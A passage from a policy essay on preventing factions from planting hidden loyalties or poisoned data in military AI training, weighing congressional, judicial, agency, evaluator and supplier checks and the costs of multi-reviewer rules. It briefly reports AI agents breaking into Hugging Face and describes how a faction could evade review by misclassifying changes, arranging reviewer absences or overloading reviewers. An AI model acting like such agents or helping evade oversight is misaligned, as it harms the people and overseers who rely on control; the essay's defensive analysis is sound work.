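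Congress tried a less direct method when it leased Washington's two main airports to a regional authority, on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. The members supposedly served as individual users of the airports. In 1991 the Court rejected this too, in a case between the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority and a group of residents who objected to aircraft noise. The Court reasoned that agents of Congress couldn't hold the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress had to pass a bill if it was a legislative one. Congress therefore presumably couldn't put its members on an AI review board by making their seats a condition of paying for the computers.

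### Money, reports and waiting periods

Congress can still attach conditions to funding. It could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on deploying a model unless two people from separate organizations had approved every training change. This would set the rule in advance without giving any member of Congress a say over a particular change.

Congress can also require the executive to report a decision and wait before acting on it, an arrangement the Supreme Court accepted in *Chadha*. For large arms sales, the president generally has to notify Congress 15 or 30 days before the sale goes ahead. Congress can stop the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion of sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the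 United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

A waiting period for training changes would likewise give Congress time to object but no veto. If a 30-day wait applied to any change that altered whose instructions a model puts first, a committee could use that time to question the reviewers, hear from anyone who had refused to sign and tell the public as much as it could. The wait would work best when the executive had described the change honestly. Committee staff would be unlikely to notice a poisoned dataset labelled as routine maintenance among the 2,400 changes that the review office in the earlier examples handles each year.

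Congressional committees sometimes have more influence by custom than the law gives them. The Pentagon has long asked the relevant committees to agree before it moves large sums between accounts. After *Chadha*, they can't legally require their agreement, but they still write the Pentagon's budget for the next year. In March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards a border wall without their agreement. The custom had worked for decades, but it failed when the president cared enough about the result. A reviewer's refusal would also matter most in that situation.

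### Germany's budget committee

The German parliament, the Bundestag, has more direct control over military purchases. The defence ministry has long had to bring contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee before signing them. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior party in the governing coalition, refused to support the defence minister's plan to arm drones. The committee approved the weapons only in April 2022, under a new government.

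In a parliamentary system, legislators can be among the required approvers, but they are less independent of the executive because the government usually has a majority on the committee and the chancellor's party can end its own members' careers. The minister had trouble in 2020 because she needed votes from a party with its own leaders and voters. If one party had held a majority alone, the committee might have been little more independent of her than her own staff. A spending threshold would also work poorly for selecting training changes to review, since a poisoned dataset may cost almost nothing.

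The Bundestag also elects a commissioner for the armed forces, who can demand documents and visit any unit without warning. Soldiers can complain directly to the commissioner, whom the defence minister can't dismiss. The commissioner has no veto, but a reviewer whose superior has ordered him to sign could complain to someone outside the chain of command.

### The surveillance court

American federal judges have the strongest protection of any candidate. They serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and the president can't tell them how to rule. They also sometimes approve secret executive acts. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to decide applications to spy on suspected foreign agents in the United States. The chief justice picks its 11 judges from serving district judges, for terms of up to seven years. A single judge usually decides each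 application after hearing only from the government.

From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received about 34,000 applications and denied 11. Critics call it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these figures left out changes the government made after questions from the court. Over three months that year, 24.4% of the matters the government submitted were substantively changed because of the court's inquiries or actions. Later statistics include some of these changes. Of 1,614 applications in 2017, the court modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely.

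Walton's answer is fair, but neither set of figures measures how often the court approved applications it should have refused. The refusal rate could be low because applicants prepare their applications carefully or because judges don't check them closely enough. The surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, is more informative because the Justice Department's inspector general later checked the files. Four different judges had each approved one application, the original or one of its three renewals. The inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email used in preparing the last renewal, and he later pleaded guilty.

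The FBI had no power over any of those judges' careers, but all four relied on the FBI's account of the facts. A judge reviewing a dataset would likewise have to rely on the programme's own description unless she had the original files and her own technical staff. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside experts to argue about new legal questions. A review court could go further and appoint an expert to argue against every important change before an independent judge rules on it.

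It is doubtful whether American judges could take on this work. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding cases and disputes. Surveillance orders fit the centuries-old practice of judges issuing search warrants, but no similar tradition exists for military software. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on military questions. The chief justice alone chooses all 11 surveillance judges, though he can't end their careers as judges.

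### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026, Congress seemed to have a better option, which was to create a commission with real powers whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, after Trump had dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority held that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields executive power and overruled a precedent from 1935.

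The ruling formally covers only that commission, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that dozens of similar protections are now legally vulnerable. A board that could stop a supplier from training a military model would probably be exercising executive power, because the Court understands that term to include carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank, was an exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the Court ruled that Trump had failed to let one of the bank's governors argue her case before he dismissed her. The Court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. A new board for military AI would have no such history.

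Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. But under *Bowsher*, an agency that Congress controls can't approve executive acts. Outside the courts and the Federal Reserve, a federal office therefore probably can't have both the power to approve training changes and protection from the president.

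Congress might solve part of this problem with voting rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose a review board has five members, no more than three from the president's party, and needs four votes to approve a change. If the president dismisses the two members who object, the remaining three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms replacements. The law would need to rule out temporary appointees, and even then a friendly Senate might confirm two loyalists who belong to no party. Two board members who belonged to a faction could also use the four-vote rule to block the removal of a backdoor.

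Inspectors general work inside departments, investigating waste and misconduct and reporting to both the department's head and Congress. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken a law requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

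The law protects an inspector general from removal with little more than a month's notice. Inspectors general can't veto anything, and the defense secretary can stop some of their investigations on national security grounds, though he has to tell Congress. They can still expose a plot by a colonel or a programme director, because they don't answer to either. But a reviewer who wants to report an order from the secretary has to consider whether the inspector general could be removed before the investigation ends.

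### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Private organizations are further from the president's control, and some now have staff inside the companies that train the models. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

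Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom and need its permission to publish.

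OpenAI announced its pilot on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the teams and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The difference is clearest between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI:

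| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff |
| What the company can withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Information whose release it considers infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property |
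| Publication | No company veto; METR can say publicly that redactions are excessive | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Findings from staff conversations | Same publication terms | OpenAI must formally confirm them, or Apollo must establish them independently |

A faction that controlled OpenAI's leadership could use Apollo's terms to keep it away from the two engineers who knew about a planted loyalty. This would be harder at Anthropic, because METR could talk to more people and wouldn't need the company to confirm what those people said.

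Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers got six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers, Mother Jones reports. The pilots are longer, with Apollo's lasting four months and Transluce's six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

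Evaluators need to be present during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. However, Apollo is mainly looking for models that covertly work against their developers. If an executive has ordered a secret loyalty, a model that serves him is doing what at least one of its developers intended. Apollo's access to training data could help it find such a loyalty, but somebody would have to ask it to look for one.

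These evaluators also can't stop a training run. They can publish their findings afterwards, which makes them closer to inspectors than to second signers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight in decisions. To become an approver, an evaluator would need a contract under which the company can't train a change into a model without the evaluator's digital signature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which would at least make it harder for a company to remove them.

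The president could still exclude evaluators from reviewing a classified model, because he controls the security clearances they need to see the data. In April 2025, Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed a former official who had contradicted him about the 2020 election. Members of Congress and federal judges have access to classified information because of their office, so he can't exclude them in this way.

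### The White House accord and state auditing laws

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

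This arrangement helps protect against capture from the top, because the president doesn't choose the auditor. But the company does, so the arrangement is weak against a faction among the company's leaders. It would help if the board committee, rather than the chief executive, hired and dismissed the auditor. Even then, an auditor who checks whether controls are working may never look at a particular training change.

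State legislators have addressed auditors' independence in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The Californian bill, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to it. Rules on financial ties can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company or hopes for a job there, but they are less effective against one who wants the company to hire him again. To address this, a state could assign auditors from its list at random and pay them from a central fund, as the regulator did in Gujarat. However, the state couldn't give them clearance to examine classified work.

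### When a supplier refuses the Pentagon

A supplier could also act as the outside approver, since its engineers have to make the change. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a test of whether a company can refuse such a large customer. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, rather than changes to its training, but a supplier refusing such a change would face similar pressure.

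The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that in late February 2026, Hegseth said that if the company didn't drop these exceptions, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, or designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic kept them. On February 27 the president told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

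The department based the designation on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under one of the laws was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

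On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the company's actions mattered, not its motives. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

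On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing its reversals of rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

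So far, a supplier can refuse, but the Pentagon can replace it. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the work, while eight other companies agreed to supply the classified networks. A supplier's veto covers only its own model. Suppose five companies could train a planning model, and each has a 90% chance of refusing an improper change. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will agree. But they may not decide independently, because they have all seen what happened to Anthropic.

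The appeals court's reasoning also makes it harder to use the company as a check, because a company needs control over training to refuse a bad change, and the court treated that control as a reason the company could be a risk. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed military version, but the court relied on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to offer updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

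The Pentagon's fear has some basis, since a supplier's leaders could also belong to a faction. Requiring signatures from both the supplier and the government would address much of that fear, because neither could then change the model alone. But the supplier's signature is a weaker check if the government can punish the supplier for withholding it. A law could protect a supplier that refuses a training change and explains why to a congressional committee, while leaving the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere for ordinary reasons. Courts would still have to determine the Pentagon's real reason, as Judge Lin did.

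### Who gave outsiders the authority?

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not METR or Anthropic's executives. The Pentagon argued in the dispute that private AI companies shouldn't dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Roberts argued similarly in *Slaughter* that officials the president can remove are accountable to him, and through him to the people. An outsider with a veto could block a lawful policy that most voters support, and those voters couldn't remove the outsider.

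But Congress also has elected authority over the armed forces. The Constitution gives it the power to make rules for them and to fund them, so it can require an outside signature without giving itself the power to sign. A secret loyalty also breaks the link between voters and the military that Roberts wants to protect, because if a planning model favours one general's orders, the president has lost some of his control without knowing it.

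This reply is persuasive when the outsider has a narrow job, such as checking whether a change matches its written description and whether that description gives anyone authority that the law doesn't. It is much less persuasive when he refuses approval because he dislikes a lawful policy. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons may well be wise, but elected legislators have a better claim to set such limits for every supplier.

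An outsider who suspects a hidden loyalty will sometimes be wrong, so elected leaders need a way to proceed. Congress could let the president override a refusal in writing, after giving the outsider's reasons to the leaders of both parties and waiting 30 days. A president determined to misuse the model could still do it, but he would have to put his name to the change, and his opponents would have a month to ask a court or the public to stop him.

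## What the measures cost in delay, expertise and blocked work

A 30-day wait before a president can override an outsider's refusal would delay honest presidents as well as dishonest ones. Every other safeguard against factional capture also hinders honest work. These safeguards can cause delays, take up staff time, lead reviewers to wrongly refuse sound changes, and create deadlock when nobody qualified can sign. They can also reduce expertise, because a lottery matches reviewers to work slightly less well and rotated reviewers take their knowledge with them. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in a military training pipeline, so any estimate has to start from assumed numbers.

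### Waiting for the slowest reviewer

Suppose a reviewer takes three days on average to return a decision, and the times follow an exponential distribution. Most reviews then come back fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. A reviewer who has already had a file for a week will still need another three days on average.

If two reviewers start at the same time, the first finishes after 1.5 days on average, because either of them could be first. The other then needs three more days, so the change waits 4.5 days. With three reviewers, the average gaps are 1, 1.5 and 3 days, which add up to 5.5. In general, n reviewers who each take m days on average will together take

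m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If the reviewers work one after another, two take six days and three take nine. The office should therefore send the file to all of them at once, which also makes it easier to keep them from seeing each other's decisions.

The estimate of 5.5 days holds only if the office hires more people so that the additional reviews don't slow anyone down. In the earlier example of a 40-person office, each person reviews 120 changes a year, or about one every two working days. If each review takes 1.2 days of work, reviewers are busy 60% of the time. If changes arrive at random and reviewers take them in order, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.2/(1 − 0.6), or three days.

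Adding a third reviewer to every change would raise each reviewer's load to 180 reviews and keep them busy 90% of the time. The wait for one reviewer would then average 1.2/(1 − 0.9), or 12 days, and the slowest of three would take 22 days. To keep the delay at 5.5 days, the office would need 60 reviewers instead of 40.

### What a third random approver buys

Honest reviewers sometimes refuse sound changes because they misunderstand them or are being cautious. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of sound changes, the chance that at least one of two reviewers refuses a given change is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. With three reviewers, it is 14.3%. Out of 2,400 sound changes a year, two reviewers would block about 234 and three would block about 342. Authors could appeal, or explain the change and resubmit it, but this would take up more of the reviewers' time.

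Two independent reviewers block slightly more sound changes than two similar ones, because similar reviewers more often refuse the same changes. If the correlation between their mistaken refusals were 0.3, two reviewers would block 8.3% of sound changes, compared with 9.8% if their mistakes were independent. The office shouldn't choose similar reviewers for this reason, since they would probably also miss the same bad changes.

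A third random approver makes it much harder for a small faction to get a change through. In the earlier example of 6 conspirators in a pool of 40, the chance that conspirators fill every seat falls from 1.9% to 0.2% in a single draw, and the chance that this happens at least once in 50 draws falls from 62% to about 10%. Even if the office hires enough people, the third approver delays each change by one more day. It also adds 2,400 reviews and 108 wrongly blocked changes a year.

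The office could instead draw three reviewers and accept the decision of any two:

| Rule | Average wait | Sound changes blocked | Faction of 6 in 40 can pass a bad change | Faction can block a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 days | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Both of two | 4.5 days | 9.8% | 1.9% | 28% |
| All of three | 5.5 days | 14.3% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Any two of three | 2.8 days | 0.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

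Requiring approval from two of three reviewers is quick because the office rarely has to wait for the slowest one. This rule blocks very little honest work, and a small faction can seldom use it to stop the removal of a backdoor. But the faction gets a bad change through nearly three times as often as it would if there were two reviewers and both had to agree, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

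The best rule therefore depends on the change. An office could require all three signatures for changes that affect whose instructions a model puts first, but only two to restore a version that reviewers had already approved. Someone would have to decide which rule applies to each change, and a faction would want that role because it could classify its own changes as needing only two signatures.

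### Days when nobody can sign

Requiring approvers from separate organizations can also cause delays, because a person in one organization can't stand in for an absent person in another. Suppose two organizations must both sign, each has two qualified people, and each person is away 20% of the time. Each organization has nobody available 4% of the time, so the chance that at least one has nobody is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is about 19 working days a year. If any two of the four people could sign, there would be too few reviewers on only 2.7% of days.

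Small changes to the example make the problem much worse. If one of the four people wrote the change and so can't review it, the chance that some organization has nobody available to review it rises to 23%. In a war, other duties might keep people away half the time, and the chance would then be 44% even if none of the four wrote the change. Both calculations assume that absences are independent, but colleagues tend to take the same holidays. A third qualified person in each organization would cut the original 7.8% to 1.6%, if the organizations could find them.

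### Whether any valid set of approvers exists

Counting the people available can miss some deadlocks. Wang and Li's *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* examines how to tell whether a group of people can finish a task under a given set of rules. It describes a workflow as a series of steps, each with a list of people allowed to do it. Rules can also link the people who do different steps, for example by requiring that they be different people or have no conflict of interest. A valid plan assigns each step to one authorized person without breaking a rule, and a workflow is satisfiable if at least one valid plan exists.

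Suppose a change needs one person to check the data and another to check the scoring code, and the two must come from different services. Ana from the Army and Ben from the Navy can check data. Carla from the Navy and Dev from the Army can check code. The only valid pairs are Ana with Carla and Ben with Dev. If Ben and Carla are away, Ana and Dev have the skills to do both checks but can't review the change together because both are in the Army. If each reviewer is away 20% of the time, independently of the others, no valid pair is available on 13% of days.

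dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, point out that such rules can leave people unable to finish a task without breaking policy. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) compares this to a denial of service, the term for an attack that makes a system unavailable. The comparison is apt for a review office, since a faction may want to cause the deadlock.

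Wang and Li prove that checking whether a valid plan exists is NP-complete, and so potentially slow in large cases, even if the only rule is that certain steps need different people. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, with steps as the points and people as the colours. But they note that the hard cases have far more steps than people, which is rare in real organizations.

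The office can use a shortcut when there are few steps. If there are k steps and the rules require only that certain steps have different people, the office can leave any step with at least k authorized people until last, because the other steps use up at most k − 1 of them. It then only has to try combinations for the remaining steps. With four steps, there are at most 256 combinations, however many people the office employs. A similar shortcut exists when the rules also require the same person for some steps.

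Rules such as "from different services" or "never served together" probably prevent any shortcut of this kind. But with 40 people and three steps, a computer can check all 64,000 possible plans almost instantly. A review office should run this check before it adopts a new rule and whenever someone leaves.

Resiliency means that people can still finish the task when some of them are absent. Wang and Li define three levels, each with a limit of t absences:

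- Static resiliency covers up to t people who are away before the work starts.
- Decremental resiliency also covers people who leave partway through and don't come back, up to t in total.
- Dynamic resiliency lets people leave and return, with up to t away at any one time. This is the hardest level to achieve.

They define the last two as a game. Before each step, an opponent removes some people, and then the office assigns someone who is still there. The group is resilient if the office can finish no matter what the opponent does.

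The four reviewers in the example have static resiliency for one absence. If Carla is away on Monday morning, the office uses Ben and Dev. But they don't have decremental resiliency. If Ana signs first and Carla then leaves, Dev can't complete the review, because he and Ana are both in the Army. The office can reduce this risk by confirming that both reviewers are available and having them work at the same time. It could also let Ben repeat the data check, but that would waste Ana's work.

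The game suits this subject better than the 20% figure, because a faction with a friend who controls the duty roster can choose who is absent. That friend could send Carla to a conference the day after Ana signs. Wang and Li mention delegation, in which an absent person hands their authority to somebody else, as a possible remedy they hadn't yet studied. A review office would need to limit delegation tightly, or a faction could take over an honest reviewer's authority by arranging his absence and choosing his delegate.

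### Too few people to judge the changes

Adding reviewers and organizations helps only if there are enough qualified people to do the reviews. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon has too few. They report that its Responsible AI office lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order just as it was improving its tests. Hegseth also cut the staff of the independent office for operational testing by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In their view, no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required.

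Kane and Chaudhry discuss testing finished models. Fewer people can find a hidden loyalty in training data, so the shortage of qualified reviewers for training changes is probably worse.

Hiring won't help quickly, because a security clearance takes most of a year. Suppose it takes ten months, and each reviewer serves for two years. If the office starts looking for a replacement only when someone leaves, each seat will be empty 29% of the time. To keep 40 seats filled, the office would have to bring in 20 new people a year and have about 17 waiting for clearance at any time. Shorter terms would make this harder, and so would dividing the reviewers among several organizations. Five people who understand the scoring code may be enough for one office, but four organizations with two each would need eight.

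Kane and Chaudhry suggest that Congress fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. They name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluation. These institutions might also supply reviewers who wouldn't have to wait for a clearance. The reviewers would be outside the military chain of command, though many would still depend on Pentagon money.

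With so few experts, an office may be tempted to fill the second reviewer position with someone who has a clearance but can't understand the change. The office would then formally have two reviewers but only one who could evaluate the change, and a faction could concentrate on that person.

### When each reviewer relies on the other

People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of bad changes. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss 4%. But if each relaxes and misses half, together they miss 25%, more than the one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do better than that reviewer only if each misses less than about 45%.

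Too much work can have a similar effect. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation that reported that people checking the output of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged suspected militants, spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. Reviewers of training changes face less pressure than officers choosing targets in a war, but a reviewer with 180 changes to read in a year may also start to trust the other signer.

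*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) observes that armies organized for conventional war give each unit a single commander, so everyone knows who is responsible and decisions take effect quickly. This is a good argument against requiring two people to agree on every order in battle. A training change is less urgent, and it can have several approvers without confusion if each is responsible for a different question. For example, one could certify that the data matches its written description, and another that the scoring code doesn't favour anyone's orders. If something turns out to be wrong, the office can then go back to the approver responsible.

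However, splitting the questions reduces the protection of having two people check the same thing. If only Ana checks the data, a faction that recruits her doesn't have to fool anyone else about it. For the most dangerous changes, the office could have two people answer each question, but it would then need four reviewers.

### Vetoes as bargaining chips

A reviewer from another service may refuse a sound change for reasons unrelated to the model. The Army might hold up a Navy dataset because the Navy held up an Army one, or because both services want the same budget. If two reviewers each independently refuse 5% of sound changes, 9.8% are blocked by at least one of them. If rivalry raises the second reviewer's refusal rate to 15%, the blocked share rises to 19%.

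In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a U.S. Navy officer, expects this sort of resistance. He writes that one service's certification of an AI model carries no formal weight with another. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy could require a completely new evaluation before using it on ship turbines. He proposes a joint certification board but doubts that the Navy's testers would accept its ruling that an Army-certified model was fit for use at sea. This is one officer's forecast, but he knows the institutions well and has little reason to exaggerate his own service's resistance.

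To make the board acceptable, Courtney suggests that the services take turns as its vice-chairs, and that certification return to the individual services if the board misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months. The deadline rule would put pressure on a slow board, but it would also give a service that wanted its old authority back a reason to have its representatives delay decisions until the board failed.

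Reviewers from rival services can also start trading favours. After a year of blocking each other's work, the Army and Navy reviewers might agree to stop asking difficult questions. This would end the delays and probably please managers, but the second signature was supposed to prevent such deals.

If reviewers had to name a specific harm each time they refused a change, they would find it harder to use their vetoes for bargaining. The office could also track whether reviewers refuse changes from another service more often than changes from their own. A large gap could mean that reviewers were hostile to the other service or too lenient with their own, and the office would still have to find out which.

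### What armies lose by guarding against coups

Governments that fear their own officers have paid a high price for protection. Talmadge describes how coup prevention affects four parts of military life:

- Rulers promote loyal officers and may hold back those who have proved themselves in combat, because an officer who can win battles can also lead a coup.
- They limit exercises, especially live-fire ones near the capital.
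- They concentrate decisions at the top and move commanders often.
- They discourage officers from sharing information with each other.

All of these practices make it harder for officers to organize a coup, but also to fight a war. Talmadge's comparison of North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975 mainly tests why governments adopt them, so it doesn't measure how much they weaken an army in battle.

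Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that precautions against coups weaken soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. Sudduth (2016) reports their main finding in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*: the more an attacking country guarded against coups relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed.

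Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that such countries also appear substantially less likely to win wars between states, even after controlling for factors such as regime type. But governments that fear coups may have other weaknesses that a statistical comparison can't fully account for. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* adds that these countries get less from each additional dollar of military spending, and argues that their leaders try to compensate by forming alliances or seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

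A review rule for changes to AI training should be far less disruptive than Saddam Hussein's restrictions on communication among commanders who had to fight together. It doesn't stop a brigade from training or a captain from talking to the unit next to his. If reviewers can't compare notes until each has recorded a decision, they go a few days without discussing one file.

Some of these problems could still arise in AI review. If the Pentagon chose reviewers for their loyalty to a president or party, it would repeat the practice of promoting loyal officers over competent ones and probably get worse reviews. If a field unit needed two signatures from Washington every time it used a model, it would lose the speed that Talmadge associates with decentralized command. Review should therefore apply mainly to changes made to the model before release, and commanders should be able to use approved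 versions without further permission.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the AI strategy memo of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The memo directs the department's AI office to arrange for the forces to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes meeting that schedule a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

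The 30-day target runs from a model's public release, so reviews during its original training may delay the release but don't use up any of the 30 days. The target matters more for military versions that need further training after the release. Suppose such a version needs five changes, and each has to pass review before work on the next can start. On average, the reviews would take 22.5 days in total with two reviewers working at the same time, and 27.5 days with three. Two reviewers working one after the other would take the full 30 days, leaving no time for training or testing.

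An office could still meet the target by reviewing related changes together or by having reviewers on call. Other approvals are a much bigger obstacle. Courtney writes that the security authorization a model needs before it can run on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry say it sometimes takes 12 to 18 months. If the office has enough staff, the extra day for a third reviewer adds little to these delays.

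Kane and Chaudhry support faster security authorization, including provisional approval for models that change often, and think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers. But they argue that evaluating what a model can do is a separate job the department can't skip, partly because commanders won't use systems they don't trust. Neither security authorization nor capability evaluation is designed to detect whether someone has slipped a hidden loyalty into the training data, so a faster version of either would not replace a review of training changes.

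The board's power to waive requirements threatens a two-person rule more than the deadline does. The board can waive the rule if the Pentagon adopts it as its own policy, but not if Congress writes it into law. The law would need to name the steps that require separate approval, because a general instruction to protect the pipeline would leave those details to the board, which could waive them.

The memo could also discourage reviewers from refusing a change. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under the memo, the AI office must rank projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. A reviewer who finds something odd in a dataset may reasonably worry about appearing in that report as the reason a project was late. Managers could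 credit reviewers for correct refusals, but they would need planted bad examples or later investigations to know which refusals were correct.

Courtney proposes, as a compromise, matching the review to the risk. Chatbots and administrative tools would go through a 72-hour automated check. Intelligence aids and logistics models that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by other services. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full joint evaluation.

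This is a sensible way to save time when reviewing for accidents and ordinary faults, but it is less suited to stopping factions. The Pentagon wants to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel through GenAI.mil. A faction might find it more useful to make a popular chatbot favour its version of events during a crisis than to control a missile system. Courtney also suggests automatic approval for the lowest-risk tools. If that meant a change went ahead whenever a reviewer missed the deadline, a faction could get its change approved by keeping the reviewer busy. When a deadline expires, the file should go to another randomly chosen reviewer instead.

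### Emergency exceptions

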